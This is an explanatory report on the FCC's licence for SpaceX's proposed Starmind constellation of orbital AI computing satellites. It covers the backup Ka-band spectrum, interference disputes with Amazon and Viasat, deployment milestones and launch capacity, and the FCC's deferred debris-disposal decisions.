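Earthjustice is an obvious candidate to sue. In Earthjustice's *Coalition Calls for Rigorous Federal Review of Space-Based Data Center Proposals*, which announced the July petition, the coalition warned: "If we have to sue so that they comply, we will." Jan Hasselman, a senior lawyer at Earthjustice, criticized the November grant for ignoring environmental effects, and PEER's director, Tim Whitehouse, called it "reckless", according to Grossman. The AAS said it was "disheartened and dismayed", but a lawsuit would cost much more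 than a public objection.

Viasat took the FCC to court over Starlink and lost in 2022. Amazon has the money for a long case and an interest in slowing a rival, but it depends on the FCC for its own satellite licences.

Foreign opponents have fewer options. They can use FCC procedures, but they must show that the decision harms them in a specific way, as it might harm a foreign observatory or satellite operator. Governments can object through the ITU, but the ITU can't revoke an American licence.

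SpaceX can also reject the grant by the same deadline. When the FCC grants an application only in part or adds conditions, the applicant has 30 days to reject the grant in writing and ask for a hearing. If it does nothing, it has accepted the grant. SpaceX is very unlikely to reject it, given how much it received. Musk wrote on X that Starmind would be a "great asset to America and the world".

Opponents who miss the December deadline will get another chance when SpaceX asks to modify its licence for the shells above 600 km. They could file comments and petitions against that request, then seek review of the decision. They would probably have to focus on the disposal plan and other changes, because the FCC tends to reject attempts to reopen matters settled in an earlier licence. If Part 100 is in force by then, they may have only 15 days to comment, half the time they had on the original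 application.

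## Which radio links does the licence cover, and on what conditions?

The licence covers two blocks of radio spectrum, each 500 MHz wide, which SpaceX may use only for backup and emergencies. Starmind's ordinary traffic would travel by laser to Starlink, then reach the ground over Starlink's radio links. Much of the argument about interference therefore concerned how often Starmind would use its own radios.

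### How data would travel

A customer's question to an AI model running on Starmind would go up to a Starlink satellite by radio, then cross by laser to a Starmind satellite. Other lasers might then pass it through the constellation to a satellite with spare computing power. The answer would return the same way. Starmind could connect to both generations of Starlink satellites. In a passage the FCC quoted in February, SpaceX described Starlink's laser network as having "petabit" capacity (a petabit is a million gigabits).

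A laser beam is so narrow that it rarely hits anything except its target. NASA still worried that the beams might disturb sensitive instruments in space, as well as star trackers, the cameras spacecraft use to work out which way they are facing. SpaceX replied in March that it had begun sharing technical details with NASA and would develop ways to avoid the problem.

SpaceX also argued that a system relying almost entirely on lasers poses little risk of interference. This is a fair description of Starmind's satellites, but anything that reaches the ground through Starlink uses Starlink's frequencies, under Starlink's licences. Text answers would add little to that traffic, but generated video or large sets of training data would add much more. If Starlink's ground links filled up, SpaceX would have to seek more spectrum for Starlink.

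Starmind satellites carry radios in case their lasers fail. In a letter of 29 May answering questions from FCC staff, SpaceX (2026) called the radios "cold backup", meaning that a satellite's radios stay off until its laser equipment has trouble. Normally, no satellite would be transmitting by radio.

### The frequencies

Both blocks are in the Ka-band, a range of high frequencies that many satellite internet systems use. The downlink carries signals from the satellite to the ground, and the uplink carries them the other way.

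| | Downlink | Uplink |
|---|---|---|
| Request as the FCC described it in February | 18.3–19.3 GHz | 28.6–29.1 GHz |
| Request as FCC staff described it by May | 18.8–19.3 GHz | 28.6–29.1 GHz |
| Starmind order | 18.8–19.3 GHz | 28.6–29.1 GHz |

By May, six months before the grant, the description of the downlink band no longer included its lower half, and SpaceX did not object. The wider range was probably a mistake, because SpaceX wrote in its *Waiver Requests*, filed with the January application, that it wanted only the part of the Ka-band where NGSO systems have primary status, the highest rank. In the downlink band, that part begins at 18.8 GHz. Neither SpaceX nor the FCC is known to have explained the change.

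SpaceX would have had difficulty getting the lower half anyway. Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, have priority there. Weather satellites also use 18.6–18.8 GHz to measure faint natural emissions from the Earth, and transmissions from other satellites can drown these out. When the FCC (2020) licensed Amazon's first constellation, it approved frequencies on either side of that range but none within it.

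Losing this spectrum should affect SpaceX very little. The company plans to build its radio links from 5 MHz channels, and 100 of those fit into the downlink block it received. Amazon's licence also covers both of Starmind's blocks, so Amazon had a direct interest in how SpaceX would use them.

### What happens when a satellite has to call the ground

SpaceX must operate without causing harmful interference and without protection from interference by others. CircleID reports that SpaceX must coordinate with existing and future operators of fixed-satellite services, which link satellites with ground stations at fixed locations, on these frequencies. If a transmission causes documented harmful interference, SpaceX must suspend it immediately until it fixes the problem.

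If the lasers fail on a Starmind satellite 560 km up, its radio transmissions to a SpaceX ground station could interfere with a nearby Amazon station. The Starmind satellite may line up for a few seconds with the Amazon satellite that Amazon's antenna is tracking. If it transmits on the same frequency during those seconds, the antenna will receive both signals.

SpaceX has to prevent this. It could change channels, use a different ground station or wait until the satellites have moved apart. If Amazon still documented harmful interference, SpaceX would have to stop transmitting. But if Amazon's signal drowned out the failing satellite's telemetry, SpaceX would have to accept the interference.

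The duty to stop would protect Amazon less than good coordination beforehand. For ordinary communications, FCC rules define harmful interference as interference that seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts a service, so a single burst lasting a few seconds may not qualify. To complain, Amazon would also have to work out which satellite caused the interference.

The duty could also conflict with safety. In May, SpaceX warned that because the radios would come on only when a satellite was in trouble, restrictions beyond the normal rules could cause it to lose satellites. An operator that can't reach a satellite can't steer it away from a collision. Suspending one transmission would seldom cause the loss of a satellite, since the operator could use other channels or reach it from other ground stations along its path. There would be less time to do so if the satellite's battery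 was failing or a close approach was due within the hour.

SpaceX plans to limit interference by using narrow beams that send little energy sideways. It would mostly communicate with its existing ground stations, which already operate under sharing rules. These measures are sensible for a satellite that works normally apart from its broken lasers. A tumbling satellite, however, may not be able to aim a narrow beam any better than it can aim a laser, and SpaceX gave no separate plan for that situation in its letter.

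### The spectrum waivers

#### Processing round

SpaceX asked the FCC to consider Starmind outside a processing round, arguing that a system with no claim to protection could not shut out later applicants. It cited a 2016 decision in which the FCC waived the processing-round requirement for Iridium for a similar reason. It also said waiting for a round would delay the service without helping anyone.

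Opponents apparently feared that SpaceX could block later entrants or hoard spectrum, since SpaceX rebutted those arguments in March. SpaceX had the better case on this point, because a newcomer can design its system without accommodating Starmind's signals.

The FCC decided the application individually, so it must have either waived the rule or found that the rule did not apply. The coordination condition seems to go further than SpaceX's offer to protect systems from earlier processing rounds and any that the FCC might license in the next one. CircleID describes a duty towards future operators that is not limited to the next round.

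#### Schedule S

SpaceX said that Schedule S, the FCC's standard technical form, could not accurately describe Starmind, for five reasons:

- It accepts only one fixed set of channels, while Starmind's satellites can change the width and frequency of theirs.
- An apparent software error prevented SpaceX from entering any uplink channels.
- A beam marked for commands can't also be marked for other traffic.
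- The form can't link a beam to a particular orbit. SpaceX instead listed separately which beams it had modelled at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 km.
- The satellites would use too many combinations of orbit and antenna strength to list, so SpaceX described a representative set.

The first four are mostly shortcomings of the form. The fifth left a real gap, because other operators need to know where SpaceX's satellites will be to predict when those satellites will line up with their own. No one is known to have objected specifically to the Schedule S waiver, but FCC staff asked SpaceX for the number of orbital planes at each altitude and the number of satellites in each plane.

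SpaceX responded in May with a new layout of six groups of orbits, the same number as the shells in the order. The new layout allows up to 199,880 satellites below 600 km, whereas the four-shell layout from March had left only 1,760 of the million for those altitudes. The six groups' maximums add up to almost 1.2 million, so SpaceX could not fill them all under its licence. The FCC accepted the form with this additional information when it granted the application, whether or not it formally waived the rule.

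#### Frequency allocation table

The allocation table lists which radio services may use each band. FCC staff told SpaceX that its two bands were open only to fixed-satellite services, and asked it to request a waiver because it had described its use as TT&C. The distinction matters because a satellite internet company normally sends control signals in a band assigned to its customers' traffic, and Starmind would have no regular customer traffic in the band.

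SpaceX declined to request the waiver. It argued that the definition of a fixed-satellite service depends on where the signals travel, not on what they contain. It also said that FCC rules explicitly allow TT&C in these bands and that the agency had approved similar uses for Starlink in 2022 and 2024 without a waiver. SpaceX added that the backup links might carry a small amount of other data, such as the results of a satellite's AI calculations before SpaceX disposed of the satellite.

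That example may have worked against SpaceX. CircleID reports that the licence permits only backup and emergency TT&C, which would rule out sending a customer's results by radio, even from a failing satellite. The FCC approved the frequencies, so it must have either accepted SpaceX's reading of the table or granted a waiver that SpaceX had not requested, but which it did is unconfirmed. A general ruling would help Starcloud and Blue Origin more than a waiver for one company.

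### Could a million backup radios cause interference?

SpaceX said Viasat's objection falsely assumed that all the satellites would use the Ka-band continuously. Amazon also raised interference, and SpaceX accused both companies of recycling old arguments about satellites lining up. SpaceX repeated that a radio would come on only to fix the lasers on one satellite, and only until the repair was done.

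FCC staff asked how many satellites SpaceX expected to be operating by radio at once, and the company answered zero. That is a good answer for normal conditions, but it gives no maximum and is less convincing for a fault that affects many satellites together, such as a bad software update or a severe solar storm. If 1% of the full constellation lost its lasers, 10,000 satellites would need radio contact, nearly as many as Starlink has in space today.

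A software failure in Starlink's core network interrupted service around the world for about two and a half hours in July 2025. The failure didn't involve the satellites' lasers, but it showed that a single fault can spread through a whole constellation.

Even then, 10,000 satellites would probably not all transmit at once, because SpaceX could contact only as many as its available ground antennas could follow and could queue the rest. A long delay in regaining control is more likely. SpaceX would then be under the most pressure to keep transmitting at a time when its rivals had the most reason to object. It is unconfirmed whether the FCC limited how many satellites may transmit at once.

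#### Geostationary satellites

Viasat had another reason to worry, because it operates geostationary satellites in these bands, where the FCC gives NGSO systems priority. In the downlink band, geostationary services must operate without protection from NGSO systems. SpaceX's promises were mainly to other users with primary status, so they may not cover Viasat's geostationary satellites. The order's coordination duty could help Viasat, because CircleID describes it as covering fixed-satellite operators in general.

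SpaceX claimed that Viasat had used the bands illegally for more than seven years and urged the FCC to cancel Viasat's licences. Amazon had also opposed Viasat's use of this spectrum in November 2025, when it objected to the authorization of a Viasat satellite. Viasat's alleged violations are a separate issue from its engineering objection that Starmind would cause interference.

#### Links on the ground

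WISPA, a trade association for broadband providers, and Cambium Networks, a wireless equipment maker, were concerned about microwave links between fixed points on the ground. Some of these links use the same frequencies as Starmind's downlink.

SpaceX replied that its signals would stay within the limits on power flux density, the radio power reaching each square metre of ground. Ground links also point almost horizontally, while satellite ground stations must point at least five degrees above the horizon, so they seldom point at each other. Cambium worried about the combined power of many satellites. SpaceX cited a 2024 decision in which the FCC rejected that concern for a nearby band because satellites and ground links had long shared such bands without trouble. Those earlier constellations were much smaller, but the comparison is reasonable if very few Starmind satellites transmit.

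Another of SpaceX's arguments fits poorly with its application. SpaceX pointed out that the remaining ground links date from applications made by June 2000, and that satellite licensees can make them shut down with six months' notice. But SpaceX has promised to cause no interference and claim no protection, so it should not expect other users to shut down for it. In May, it also listed users on the ground among those it would protect.

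#### Radio telescopes

The AAS feared that harmonics from the whole constellation would add up. Harmonics are unwanted signals at multiples of a transmitter's frequency that can fall in bands used by radio telescopes. SpaceX promised to filter them and argued that they would not increase with the size of the constellation, because the radios would normally be off. It also noted that no radio astronomy band lies next to its own, but this does not address harmonics, which appear at much higher frequencies.

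#### Power limits and government satellites

SpaceX committed to the FCC's existing limits on power reaching the ground and on signals outside its assigned bands. It also accepted the default limits that apply when two NGSO operators can't agree on how to share spectrum. It is unconfirmed whether the Starmind order adds stricter power limits.

Federal agencies also have satellite rights in the downlink band, and the FCC normally requires commercial operators to coordinate with them before transmitting. Starmind's licence probably includes this requirement, but the exact condition is unconfirmed.

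### The March 2026 spectrum proposal

In March 2026, the FCC made a separate proposal on spectrum for new space activities, in SB Docket 26-54. It addressed a general problem that Starmind also raises, that spacecraft used for something other than communications can still need radio to stay under control.

The FCC could approve Starmind without first adopting the proposal. A proposed rule has no legal force until it is adopted, and SpaceX had asked for bands that satellites already use. It is unconfirmed whether the FCC relied on any of the proposal's reasoning in the Starmind order.

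Final rules could still affect Starmind. If the FCC opened other bands to control signals for businesses in orbit, SpaceX could apply to add those bands to its licence, perhaps with better protection from interference than it has now. That would be most useful in a mass failure, when SpaceX would have thousands of satellites to recover and currently has no claim to protection.

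## How many satellites must SpaceX deploy, and by when?

SpaceX must have one Starmind satellite operating by 25 November 2033, 100,000 by the same date in 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and a million by 2040, according to EconoTimes. These deadlines are conditions for keeping the licence. SpaceX could stop well short of a million and lose only the right to deploy the rest.

### The four deadlines

The ordinary Part 25 schedule would have required SpaceX to have half a million satellites in orbit a year before its current deadline for the first one.

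| Time after the grant | Date | Ordinary Part 25 schedule | Starmind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | November 2032 | 500,000 | None |
| 7 years | November 2033 | – | 1 |
| 9 years | November 2035 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 12 years | November 2038 | – | 500,000 |
| 14 years | November 2040 | – | 1,000,000 |

Starmind's dates match the schedule that the FCC adopted in July for constellations outside a processing round. Under Part 100, operators of these constellations must have one satellite in orbit within seven years, 10% of the constellation within nine, half within 12 and all within 14. The FCC copied these intervals from the ITU so that operators would not have to follow two timetables.

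The Space Bureau may have applied the old Part 25 rules but replaced their deadlines with those in Part 100, so the match does not prove that it decided the whole case under the new rules. CircleID reports that Starmind's licence lasts 15 years from when SpaceX certifies its first working satellite, as under Part 25. A Part 100 licence normally lasts 20 years from the day of the grant.

If the reported term is right, launching early would make the licence expire sooner. If a satellite were certified in early 2027, the 15-year licence would expire in early 2042, less than two years after the deadline for the full constellation. If SpaceX waited until November 2033, the licence would last until 2048. This probably won't affect SpaceX's plans much, because the FCC has granted most applications to renew satellite licences.

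### What SpaceX wanted waived

SpaceX asked the FCC to drop the milestones and the surety bond. In its *Waiver Requests*, it argued that a system with no claim to priority posed no risk of warehousing (holding spectrum or orbits without using them). SpaceX also quoted the FCC's view, from its 2025 proposal, that a bond has "little benefit" for systems of this kind.

SpaceX wanted to be exempt from both the milestones and the bond. It received a longer schedule for the milestones, and Canales reports that it owes no bond under the new rules. It is unconfirmed whether the Bureau also granted a formal waiver.

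The distinction may not matter for long. Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 1)* says that once Part 100 takes effect, existing operators outside processing rounds can generally switch to the new milestones. Many will also be released from their bonds immediately.

An ordinary bond would have been too small to affect SpaceX's decisions anyway. Under Part 25, the bond starts at $1 million and rises to $5 million over six years, so SpaceX could have lost at most $5 per authorized satellite. Even the $10 million bond for processing rounds under Part 100 would come to $10 per satellite.

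The FCC had proposed a much more expensive requirement in 2025, with bonds for all NGSO systems of at least 200 satellites. Amazon calculated that an operator of 15,000 satellites would have needed a $135 million bond. At the same rate per satellite, Starmind's would have been $9 billion. The FCC instead adopted a flat bond, saying that it did not want to influence the size of operators' constellations, and limited the requirement to processing rounds.

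An operator risks little by requesting too many satellites, because the bond is flat and the deadlines are longer. While the FCC was writing the rules, Viasat warned that applicants would inflate their requests and force operators of smaller systems to plan around satellites that might never exist. SpaceX also said that longer deadlines would encourage speculative applications, although it was referring to systems in processing rounds.

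The FCC replied that operators without priority are less able to keep others out of the spectrum, and that annual regulatory fees give operators a reason to surrender licences they don't need. The first argument is stronger for frequencies than for orbits.

TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, called milestones a "critical first line of defense" against premature and oversized applications. It also complained that operators had gamed the system by repeatedly asking for more time. Starmind's first meaningful milestone comes in 2035, because the earlier requirement to deploy one satellite doesn't test whether SpaceX can carry out a plan for a million.

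### How quickly SpaceX would have to launch

If SpaceX met only the minimum requirement at each stage, it would have to add satellites at the average rates below. The last two columns assume that Starmind satellites would last about five years, as Starlink satellites are designed to, and that each Starship would carry 60 of them. SpaceX plans to carry about that many of its next, larger Starlink satellites per launch, but Starmind satellites could be heavier or lighter.

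| Period | Satellites added | Added per year | Added per day | Launched per year with replacements | Starship launches per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2033 to November 2035 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 137 | 50,000 | 830 |
| November 2035 to November 2038 | 400,000 | 133,000 | 365 | 133,000 | 2,200 |
| November 2038 to November 2040 | 500,000 | 250,000 | 685 | 300,000 | 5,000 |
| After November 2040 | None | 0 | 0 | 200,000 | 3,300 |

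SpaceX would need few replacement satellites until late 2038, when those from the first two years would begin to wear out. It would then have to replace about 50,000 a year while adding another 250,000. Once the constellation was complete, SpaceX would need 200,000 new satellites a year to keep the total at a million.

SpaceX launched roughly 3,000 Starlink satellites in 2025. In each of the last two years of the Starmind schedule, it would have to launch 100 times that number, on almost 14 Starship flights a day. SpaceX flew Falcon 9, its main rocket, about 165 times in 2025. Starship was still making test flights in November 2026.

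SpaceX could reduce its peak launch rate by starting earlier, but it would still have to launch an average of at least 200,000 satellites a year between November 2035 and November 2040. With five-year lifetimes, every satellite working at the end of that period must have been launched during it. For the same reason, the 2035 deadline would require an average of at least 20,000 launched a year from late 2030.

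By Canales's count, regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship flights a year, which is too few to meet even the 2035 target. If every flight carried 60 satellites and no other cargo, SpaceX could launch 8,700 a year. That would support a constellation of about 43,500, roughly four times the size of Starlink today but less than half of what the licence requires in 2035.

More approvals and lighter satellites would help, but SpaceX still needs many more launches. To reach the final rate with 145 flights a year, it would have to fit more than 2,000 satellites on each Starship. If the rocket carried 100 tonnes, each satellite could weigh no more than about 50 kg, which is hard to imagine for a computer with solar panels 70 m across.

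### The argument with Amazon

Launch capacity was central to Amazon's case against Starmind. Its March petition called the constellation a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan" and said that building it would take "centuries". At today's pace of 3,000 satellites a year, launching a million would indeed take more than 330 years. The constellation would never reach that size at this pace, because with five-year satellite lifetimes it would stop growing at 15,000.

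Amazon's conclusion depends on the pace staying about the same, which SpaceX disputes. In its January waiver requests, SpaceX said that its record of launching new services at an accelerating rate made Starmind's benefits "foreseeable rather than speculative". The first large Starlink launch carried 60 satellites in May 2019, and six years later SpaceX was launching about that many each week.

SpaceX's record is good evidence that it can build a large constellation, but much weaker evidence for Starmind, which would require another hundredfold increase in satellites, using a rocket that isn't yet in regular service and a satellite that SpaceX hasn't flown. In March, SpaceX said it would start with far fewer than a million satellites. That makes the first phase more believable, but it doesn't explain how the company would reach a million.

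Carr replied publicly that Amazon should worry about its own slow launches. He was right that Amazon was behind. According to the FCC's *Kuiper Systems LLC Application for Extension or Waiver of the Milestone Deadline* (2026), Amazon had launched 180 satellites by the end of January and expected to have about 700 in orbit by 30 July, when its licence required 1,616. But these delays show how hard deployment can be, not that SpaceX can launch a million satellites. Amazon had invested more than $10 billion and could build 30 satellites a week, but could not get enough rockets.

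The Bureau did not settle the dispute because it considered commercial viability outside its role. Investors are arguably better placed to judge that, since they know more about the business and will lose their own money if it fails. But whether SpaceX can physically launch the satellites is a separate question, and the FCC needs at least a rough answer to know how seriously other operators should take the full million.

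### SpaceX's own schedule

SpaceX reportedly plans to launch two prototypes in early 2027 and reach volume production by the end of that year. If one of the prototypes counts towards the licence, SpaceX could meet the first milestone more than six years early. Part 100 requires the satellite to work for 90 consecutive days in line with the terms of the licence. A prototype flown under a separate experimental licence might not count.

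If SpaceX reaches volume production in 2027, it would have almost eight years before the 100,000-satellite deadline, but it also has to launch the satellites. Amazon's satellites had to wait for rockets. SpaceX owns its rockets, but it still needs launch approvals and a Starship that can fly again quickly after landing.

The company was more cautious in its share-offering documents, warning that orbital computing might never be profitable and would take thousands of launches a year. Such warnings are partly routine, because companies list every serious risk to protect themselves from lawsuits, but these correctly identify the main obstacle.

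High costs could end the project long before the deadlines. Canales reviewed four independent cost models and found that computing in orbit would cost from about 1.5 times to more than three times as much as the same capacity on the ground. Cheaper launches would narrow the gap, but if it stays that wide, SpaceX will have little reason to build a large constellation, and the licence does not require it to build one.

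### If SpaceX misses a deadline

Part 100 has two penalties for a constellation outside a processing round. If the operator has no working satellite after seven years, its licence ends automatically. If it has at least one but misses a later milestone, it keeps the satellites it has deployed and the right to replace them, but loses permission for the rest. The operator must report a missed deadline within 15 days.

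The same penalties probably apply to Starmind, since its milestones come from the same schedule and Part 25 works in much the same way. If SpaceX had 20,000 satellites operating in November 2035, it could keep that many in service but would lose the right to deploy the other 980,000. The 2038 and 2040 deadlines would no longer matter unless the FCC agreed to let the constellation grow again.

Amazon had asked for a gentler system based on the ITU's rules. Under those rules, an operator that misses the first partial target is limited to ten times the number of satellites it has deployed, and one that misses the second is limited to twice the number. If SpaceX had 20,000 satellites deployed in 2035, for example, its limit would be 200,000. The FCC preferred its existing approach, which it considered clearer and more predictable.

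The four shells above 600 km could make the deadlines harder for SpaceX to meet. SpaceX can't use them until the FCC approves a final disposal plan, and some of the satellites there also need another waiver. Under Part 100, time spent waiting for such approvals counts toward the deadlines, and modifying a licence does not reset them.

The lower shells in SpaceX's May layout hold up to 199,880 satellites. That is enough for the 2035 milestone but not for the 500,000 required in 2038, so SpaceX must win approval for the upper shells and begin filling them well before 2038.

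### How Amazon got relief from its deadline

An operator that expects to miss a milestone can ask for an extension or a waiver. For an extension, it must show either that unforeseen circumstances beyond its control caused the delay or that an overriding public interest justifies more time. For a waiver, it must show special circumstances and explain why departing from the rule would serve the public better than enforcing it. Staff look at how much of the system the operator has built, what it has spent and whether it is likely to meet the final deadline.

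On 30 January 2026, the same day SpaceX submitted the Starmind application, Amazon asked the FCC for two more years to deploy half of its first constellation, or for a waiver that would let it keep launching after the July deadline. It blamed shortages and delays at its launch suppliers. SpaceX did not object to Amazon launching more satellites, but it wanted the late ones placed in a new processing round, where they would have lower priority.

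On 5 June, the Bureau granted a waiver with conditions:

- Amazon could keep deploying the rest of its 3,232 satellites after the deadline, instead of having its constellation capped.
- Satellites deployed after 30 July 2026 would temporarily lose their place in the queue for spectrum. They would regain it once Amazon had deployed half the constellation, or on 30 March 2028 at the latest. Amazon could bring that date forward by five months by proving that it had built enough satellites to reach half and booked the launches for them.
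- Amazon would forfeit its surety bond if it missed the July deadline.
- The deadline for the full constellation would remain 30 July 2029.

The Bureau chose a waiver because an extension to July 2028 would have left Amazon only a year to launch the second half of its satellites. The Bureau also wanted a second large satellite internet service to compete with Starlink. The main penalty was the temporary loss of priority, since the bond could cost Amazon no more than about $5 million, a tiny part of what it had already spent. Whether Amazon has forfeited the money is unconfirmed.

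The FCC could not easily give SpaceX the same deal. SpaceX has no spectrum priority to lose or bond to forfeit for Starmind, so the limit on the constellation would be almost the only penalty the FCC could use. The FCC could enforce that limit, waive it or set new conditions, such as restricting the altitudes at which SpaceX could add satellites.

SpaceX would also find it harder to blame a shortage of rockets, because it makes its own. It could still point to delays in launch approvals. Its best argument would probably be the public interest, since the Bureau has already said that Starmind would advance American leadership in AI. Opponents could reuse SpaceX's argument against Amazon that other operators make plans expecting the FCC to enforce its milestones. The Bureau rejected that argument in June because Amazon had shown that it intended to deploy.

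Amazon may need relief again before SpaceX faces its first demanding deadline. On 17 November, Canales wrote that Amazon's booked launches could not complete its constellation by 2029 without the Vulcan rocket. Vulcan had been due to carry nearly half of the constellation but was out of service after a failure two days earlier. The June waiver does not cover the 2029 deadline, so if Amazon misses it, the FCC will have to decide whether to cap a constellation that it has allowed to keep growing once before.

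## What has the FCC decided about collisions and the disposal of old satellites?

The FCC has accepted SpaceX's debris plan for the two Starmind shells below 600 km but still wants a final plan for the four above that altitude. It has also put off deciding whether SpaceX may leave some old satellites in space instead of bringing them down through the atmosphere.

### Why altitude matters

Traces of the atmosphere extend hundreds of kilometres above the ground. Satellites lose energy as they push through them, sink into thicker air and eventually burn up. A dead satellite at 500 km usually comes down within a few years. At 800 km it may take more than a century, and near 1,000 km it can stay in orbit for several centuries.

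These times vary with solar activity and the satellite's shape. When the Sun is active, it heats the upper atmosphere, which expands and slows satellites more. A dead Starmind satellite should fall sooner than a compact one of the same weight because its large solar panels would create more drag, but the panels would also make it more likely to be hit by debris.

A working satellite can lower itself with its thrusters, so altitude matters most when a satellite fails. If one failed near 1,000 km, it would sink slowly through the orbits of the satellites below, and their operators would have to keep moving them out of its way.

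Debris from a collision at these heights also lasts a long time. In 2009, a working Iridium satellite and a dead Russian one collided at about 790 km, between Starmind's lower and upper groups of shells. They broke into about 2,000 pieces large enough to track, and many are still in orbit.

At the start of January 2026, SpaceX announced that it would lower about 4,400 Starlink satellites from roughly 550 km to 480 km, partly so that any that failed would re-enter sooner. Later that month, it asked the FCC for permission to put Starmind satellites as high as 2,000 km.

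### The five-year disposal rule

Operators used to follow a guideline that allowed a satellite up to 25 years to fall after its mission ended. In 2022, the FCC's *Second Report and Order* cut this to five years, because the agency considered it "no longer sustainable" to let satellites come down over decades.

The rule covers satellites that end their missions in orbits below 2,000 km, or in orbits that pass through that region, and come down by uncontrolled re-entry, meaning the operator doesn't steer them to a chosen spot. They must re-enter "as soon as practicable" and within five years, according to the Federal Register notice (2024) that brought the rule into effect.

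The five years begin when the mission ends, so the rule doesn't limit how long a satellite may work. A dead satellite at 1,000 km falls too slowly to meet the limit, so an operator in high orbits can comply only by keeping enough propellant for the descent and building satellites reliable enough to use it.

### How SpaceX wants to dispose of Starmind

According to SpaceX's *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S*, an attachment to the application, some old satellites would re-enter the atmosphere, some would move to higher orbits around the Earth, and some would leave for orbits around the Sun.

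SpaceX had not chosen which higher Earth orbits it would use, but they would be above 2,000 km. It promised that a satellite left there would take more than 200 years to sink back to 2,000 km and would have less than a 1-in-100 chance of a collision over a century.

That is a small risk for one satellite, but if SpaceX left 100,000 of them there, the same limit would allow up to 1,000 to be in collisions over a century. SpaceX plans to remove all stored energy from the satellites when they arrive. This is a sensible precaution against explosions, but it leaves them with no means of control, so they couldn't move to avoid a collision.

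SpaceX would use less propellant bringing old satellites down than moving them to higher orbits or sending them around the Sun. With slow electric thrusters, a satellite at 1,000 km must change its speed by about 380 metres per second to get down to 300 km, where drag would soon bring it down. It needs about 450 metres per second to climb to 2,000 km, and more than 7,000 to escape the Earth and orbit the Sun. A solar orbit would almost eliminate the danger to other satellites, but SpaceX seems unlikely to send many there because it would take so much propellant.

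The likely advantages of leaving a satellite in space are that it doesn't pollute the atmosphere, drop surviving pieces on the ground, or have to descend through the busiest orbits.

### What the FCC deferred

FCC rules call for satellites in low orbits to re-enter, so SpaceX needs a waiver to leave any of them in space. The Bureau deferred the waiver request because it found that it had too little information to grant it. SpaceX had given limits for the disposal orbits but hadn't specified the orbits. The company must obtain the waiver before it deploys any satellite that it doesn't intend to bring down.

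Press accounts leave some doubt about whether SpaceX may already launch satellites above 600 km if it promises that they will re-enter. A reader could conclude that it may, because EconoTimes describes the shells from 500 to 1,002 km as approved, and the part of the application that the FCC deferred concerns only alternatives to re-entry.

GeekRadar, which describes the order's debris terms in the most detail, reports that SpaceX must file a licence modification with its final debris plan before deploying in any of the four upper shells, however it plans to dispose of the satellites. After filing, SpaceX would normally have to wait for the FCC to grant the modification before it takes effect.

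| Satellites | Can SpaceX deploy them now? | What SpaceX still needs on debris |
|---|---|---|
| Below 600 km | Yes, if they will re-enter | Nothing |
| Above 600 km, ending in re-entry | No | A licence modification with a final debris plan |
| Above 600 km, ending in another Earth orbit or a solar orbit | No | The modification and a waiver |

SpaceX wouldn't need the waiver if it brought every satellite down. It would still need the modification to build most of Starmind, because the lower shells in the May layout hold at most a fifth of the full constellation.

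### The January 2026 Starlink decision

In January, the Bureau had also limited its approval to orbits up to 600 km. It authorized 7,500 more second-generation Starlink satellites and deferred the remaining 14,988, including those SpaceX wanted to operate above that altitude, according to SatNews' *FCC Authorizes 7,500 Additional Starlink Gen2 Satellites for Global Gigabit Coverage* (2026).

Outlook Business' *FCC Clears 7,500 more Starlink Gen2 Satellites* reports that the FCC considered the satellites largely unproven in orbit and had concerns about safety at higher altitudes. The FCC made any expansion depend on further review and on how the satellites performed.

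Those reasons apply at least as strongly to Starmind, whose first design has never flown. Yet the FCC gave SpaceX better terms for Starmind. SpaceX already has a licence for the full number of satellites and only has to persuade the FCC that its disposal plan is good enough.

Starlink's satellites use far more radio spectrum than Starmind's, which may account for some of the Bureau's caution in January. But a dead satellite is equally dangerous whatever its purpose, so the difference in spectrum use doesn't explain why the Bureau was less cautious about the number of Starmind satellites.

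### Which debris conditions apply

SpaceX must report to the FCC twice a year. According to GeekRadar, the reports must include how many satellites are in orbit, how many have re-entered and how often SpaceX acted to avoid a close approach. If the reports also list failures, the FCC will have some evidence of how reliable the satellites are before it decides on the upper shells.

SpaceX made more detailed promises in its debris plan, and FCC licences normally hold operators to the plans in their applications:

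- A satellite will move if its chance of hitting something in a close approach exceeds 1 in 100,000. The usual threshold is 1 in 10,000. The move should reduce the chance to 1 in a million or less.
- SpaceX will register satellites before launch with the US military unit that tracks objects in orbit. Within hours of deployment, it will upload their predicted positions and the uncertainty in those predictions. It will also publish planned manoeuvres.
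- If SpaceX can't coordinate with another operator, its own satellites will do the moving.
- Each satellite will have redundant propulsion, with enough propellant to reach its disposal orbit and avoid collisions on the way.

The avoidance threshold is strict but doesn't eliminate the risk. If satellites didn't maneuver to avoid 100,000 close approaches, each with a collision risk just below the threshold, there would be about one collision on average. A million satellites would have many more close approaches than Starlink does now, so SpaceX might need a lower threshold to keep the total risk the same.

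It is unconfirmed whether the Starmind order limits the number of failed satellites. The FCC (2022) set such a limit when it approved the first second-generation Starlink satellites. It required SpaceX to stop launching if the times its failed satellites would remain in orbit added up to 100 years.

A limit of this kind would be much harder to meet in Starmind's upper shells. If dead satellites took three years to fall from 500 km, SpaceX could have 33 failures before their combined time in orbit reached 100 years. Near 1,000 km, a single failure could exceed the limit.

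No report of the order mentions a limit on the number of satellites in each stage of deployment. The 600 km boundary has an effect similar to such a limit, since SpaceX must start in orbits where drag will bring down failed satellites fairly quickly. But those orbits have room for almost 200,000 satellites, about 18 times as many as Starlink has in space.

### What the FCC's limits would allow

The FCC's main debris limits apply to each satellite, not to the constellation as a whole. SpaceX's debris plan repeats the two collision limits. The disposal standards come from the FCC's *Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age* (2020), which requires each satellite to have at least a 90% chance of successful disposal and sets a goal of 99% for large constellations.

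| Limit for each satellite | Result for a million satellites at the limit |
|---|---|
| 1-in-1,000 chance of colliding with a large object during its time in orbit | 1,000 satellites in collisions |
| 1-in-100 chance of small debris or a meteoroid preventing disposal | 10,000 satellites disabled |
| 90% chance of successful disposal | 100,000 failed disposals |
| 99% chance of successful disposal | 10,000 failed disposals |

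These figures show what the limits would allow and are not a forecast. The number of collisions could be lower than 1,000, because a crash between two Starmind satellites would count for both. But the figures cover only one set of satellites, and the same limits would apply again to each set of replacements.

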